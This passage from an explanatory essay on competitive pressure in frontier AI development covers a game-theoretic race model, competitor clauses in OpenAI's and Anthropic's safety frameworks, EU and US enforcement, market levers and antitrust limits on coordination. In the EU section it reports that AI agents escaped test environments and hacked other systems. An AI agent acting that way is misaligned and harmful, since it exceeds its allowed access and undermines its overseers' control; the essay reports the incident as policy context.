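- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
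- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

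In one case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, and it wins 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

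Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

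More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. More teams usually do too, but they can make it safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

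This result is a problem for anyone who wants developers to publish more, since benchmark scores tell each company roughly where the others stand. However, it concerns only information about capability, and the model doesn't cover whether teams would take more care if they could verify that their rivals were testing properly.

The model also assumes that the race happens once and has one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few weeks and share a market. It treats precautions only as a delay, although customers also prefer an AI system that doesn't misreport its work. It includes no regulators and assumes every team is equally hostile to every other. The percentages therefore aren't forecasts, but the model does show how teams that all dislike disasters could still make one likely.

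In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

### Competitors in safety frameworks

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower its own requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much its own safeguards can help.

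OpenAI set conditions for lowering its requirements. It has to confirm rigorously that the release happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision still drew criticism.

The duty to announce a change is valuable because outsiders would at least know about it. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the other conditions, and it could meet the last one by being slightly more careful than its least careful rival. If every developer had the same rule, they could each become less careful in turn, through small steps that each looked harmless.

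A less prominent passage allows OpenAI to take competition into account without these conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. Both passages are about safeguards, not the length of testing, though a lower requirement usually takes less testing to meet.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused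 while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. But the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to wait if it is level with a rival whose protections are poor, which is the situation the revision was written for.

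In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and later in the year it delayed a training run by at least six weeks. But it has given up its promise to wait, so employees and outsiders can no longer point to a rule that it would break by going ahead.

A rule meant to guarantee testing can also rush it. Under an earlier rule, Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months, and it found that this made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. It extended the interval to six months in 2024.

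If companies cut tests mainly because they fear their competitors, they should welcome a rule that binds them all. Some of their leaders say they do. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

### The European Union

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. That could change the result in the payoff example if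 the company thought the fine was likely.

The Commission doesn't approve these models before release. It has to find a violation afterward and act on it, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Opening an investigation doesn't require a developer to delay anything. Some lawyers also argue that the law exempts research, which would put this kind of testing outside the Commission's reach.

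If the Commission restricted a model, Europeans would lose access to it while people elsewhere kept theirs. Some developers might then launch later in Europe, or not at all.

### Orders and laws in the United States

The US government has already made developers wait. In early June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for federal agencies to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that participation was voluntary and that the framework was still unfinished at the end of the month.

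Around June 12, the U.S. government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had unveiled days earlier. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The company called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

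On June 26, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. It added that this arrangement shouldn't become "the long-term default". By July 1, the government had lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

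These orders are the clearest evidence that an outside authority can hold back a frontier model, and they worked within days. But they were a poor way to protect testing. The government was worried that the models could help hackers, not that Anthropic had skipped a test. An export control limits who can use a model but doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to release it, whereas NASA's requirements at least specify what Boeing has to prove.

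The order also had serious drawbacks. Anthropic's customers, including Americans whom the order didn't target, lost access to both models for more than two weeks. AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) describes many objections. Letting officials approve a company's customers also endangers competition, because they could use that power to favor one developer over another.

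This authority depends heavily on what the president wants. In September, Trump rejected calls from AI leaders for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

State laws are more predictable but weaker. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, but developers don't need either state's approval to release a model. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which is small for companies this large. These laws rarely give developers a reason to delay a release, so they have little downside for users.

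Legislatures are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The government issued the June orders quickly because it used export controls, which already existed.

### Customers, insurers and investors

A large customer, such as a bank or a government department, could do part of what NASA does by writing into its contract that it won't adopt a model until the developer has completed certain tests. The developer could still release the model to everyone else. Many customers would have to make the same demand to delay the release itself, but most want the newest model as soon as their competitors get it.

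Government departments have the best chance of setting a common standard because they buy a lot and can publish their requirements. A standard that only the biggest developers could afford to meet would shut smaller ones out of the market, so meeting it should cost less for less capable models.

No insurer is known to have delayed a frontier release, but insurers could charge more when a developer can't show its test results. Higher premiums would make cutting tests more expensive, though they wouldn't set a release date, and users would pay for them through higher prices. Insurers also need records of past losses to set premiums, and nobody has a long record for frontier models. An insurer may prefer to exclude AI from its policies, and would then have no reason to ask about testing.

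Investors can replace a company's leadership, but they have reason to favor both caution and speed, because either a disaster or falling behind would lower the value of their shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was promoting a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares to the public, which gives investors little reason to ask for patience.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to look beyond the shareholders' interests. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it has to approve the reviewers. Neither power lets the trust stop a release, but it could give the board a reason to stop one.

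### Agreements among developers

The two companies in the payoff example could solve their problem by agreeing to test fully. Armstrong and colleagues, drawing on their model, similarly suggest that teams build trust, agree on common aims or merge. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from coordinating or merging.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

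The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask the government for regulation. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July statement as a sign that coordination had begun earlier. The sentence about competitive pressure thus supports the race argument, but it also appears in a lawsuit against coordination, which is one way to end the race.

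To win, the subscribers must prove an agreement, and showing that several executives praised the same essay may not be enough. If there was an agreement, a concern for safety wouldn't automatically excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Developers probably take little legal risk when they warn one another about a dangerous flaw or share a test method. Agreeing on how long everyone will wait before a release is much riskier, but they would need such an agreement to escape the dilemma.

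Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself, least of all led by the company that is winning. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

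No agreement among developers is known to have delayed a release. OpenAI and Anthropic presented the pauses and delays of 2026 as their own decisions. A joint delay would disadvantage users, who would get improvements later while the leading companies kept their positions with less effort. It also wouldn't bind a developer that didn't join.

A minimum testing period set by law would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also cover developers that wouldn't join voluntarily. But a national law can't stop a foreign company from training and releasing a model at home, which is one reason Pachocki wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.
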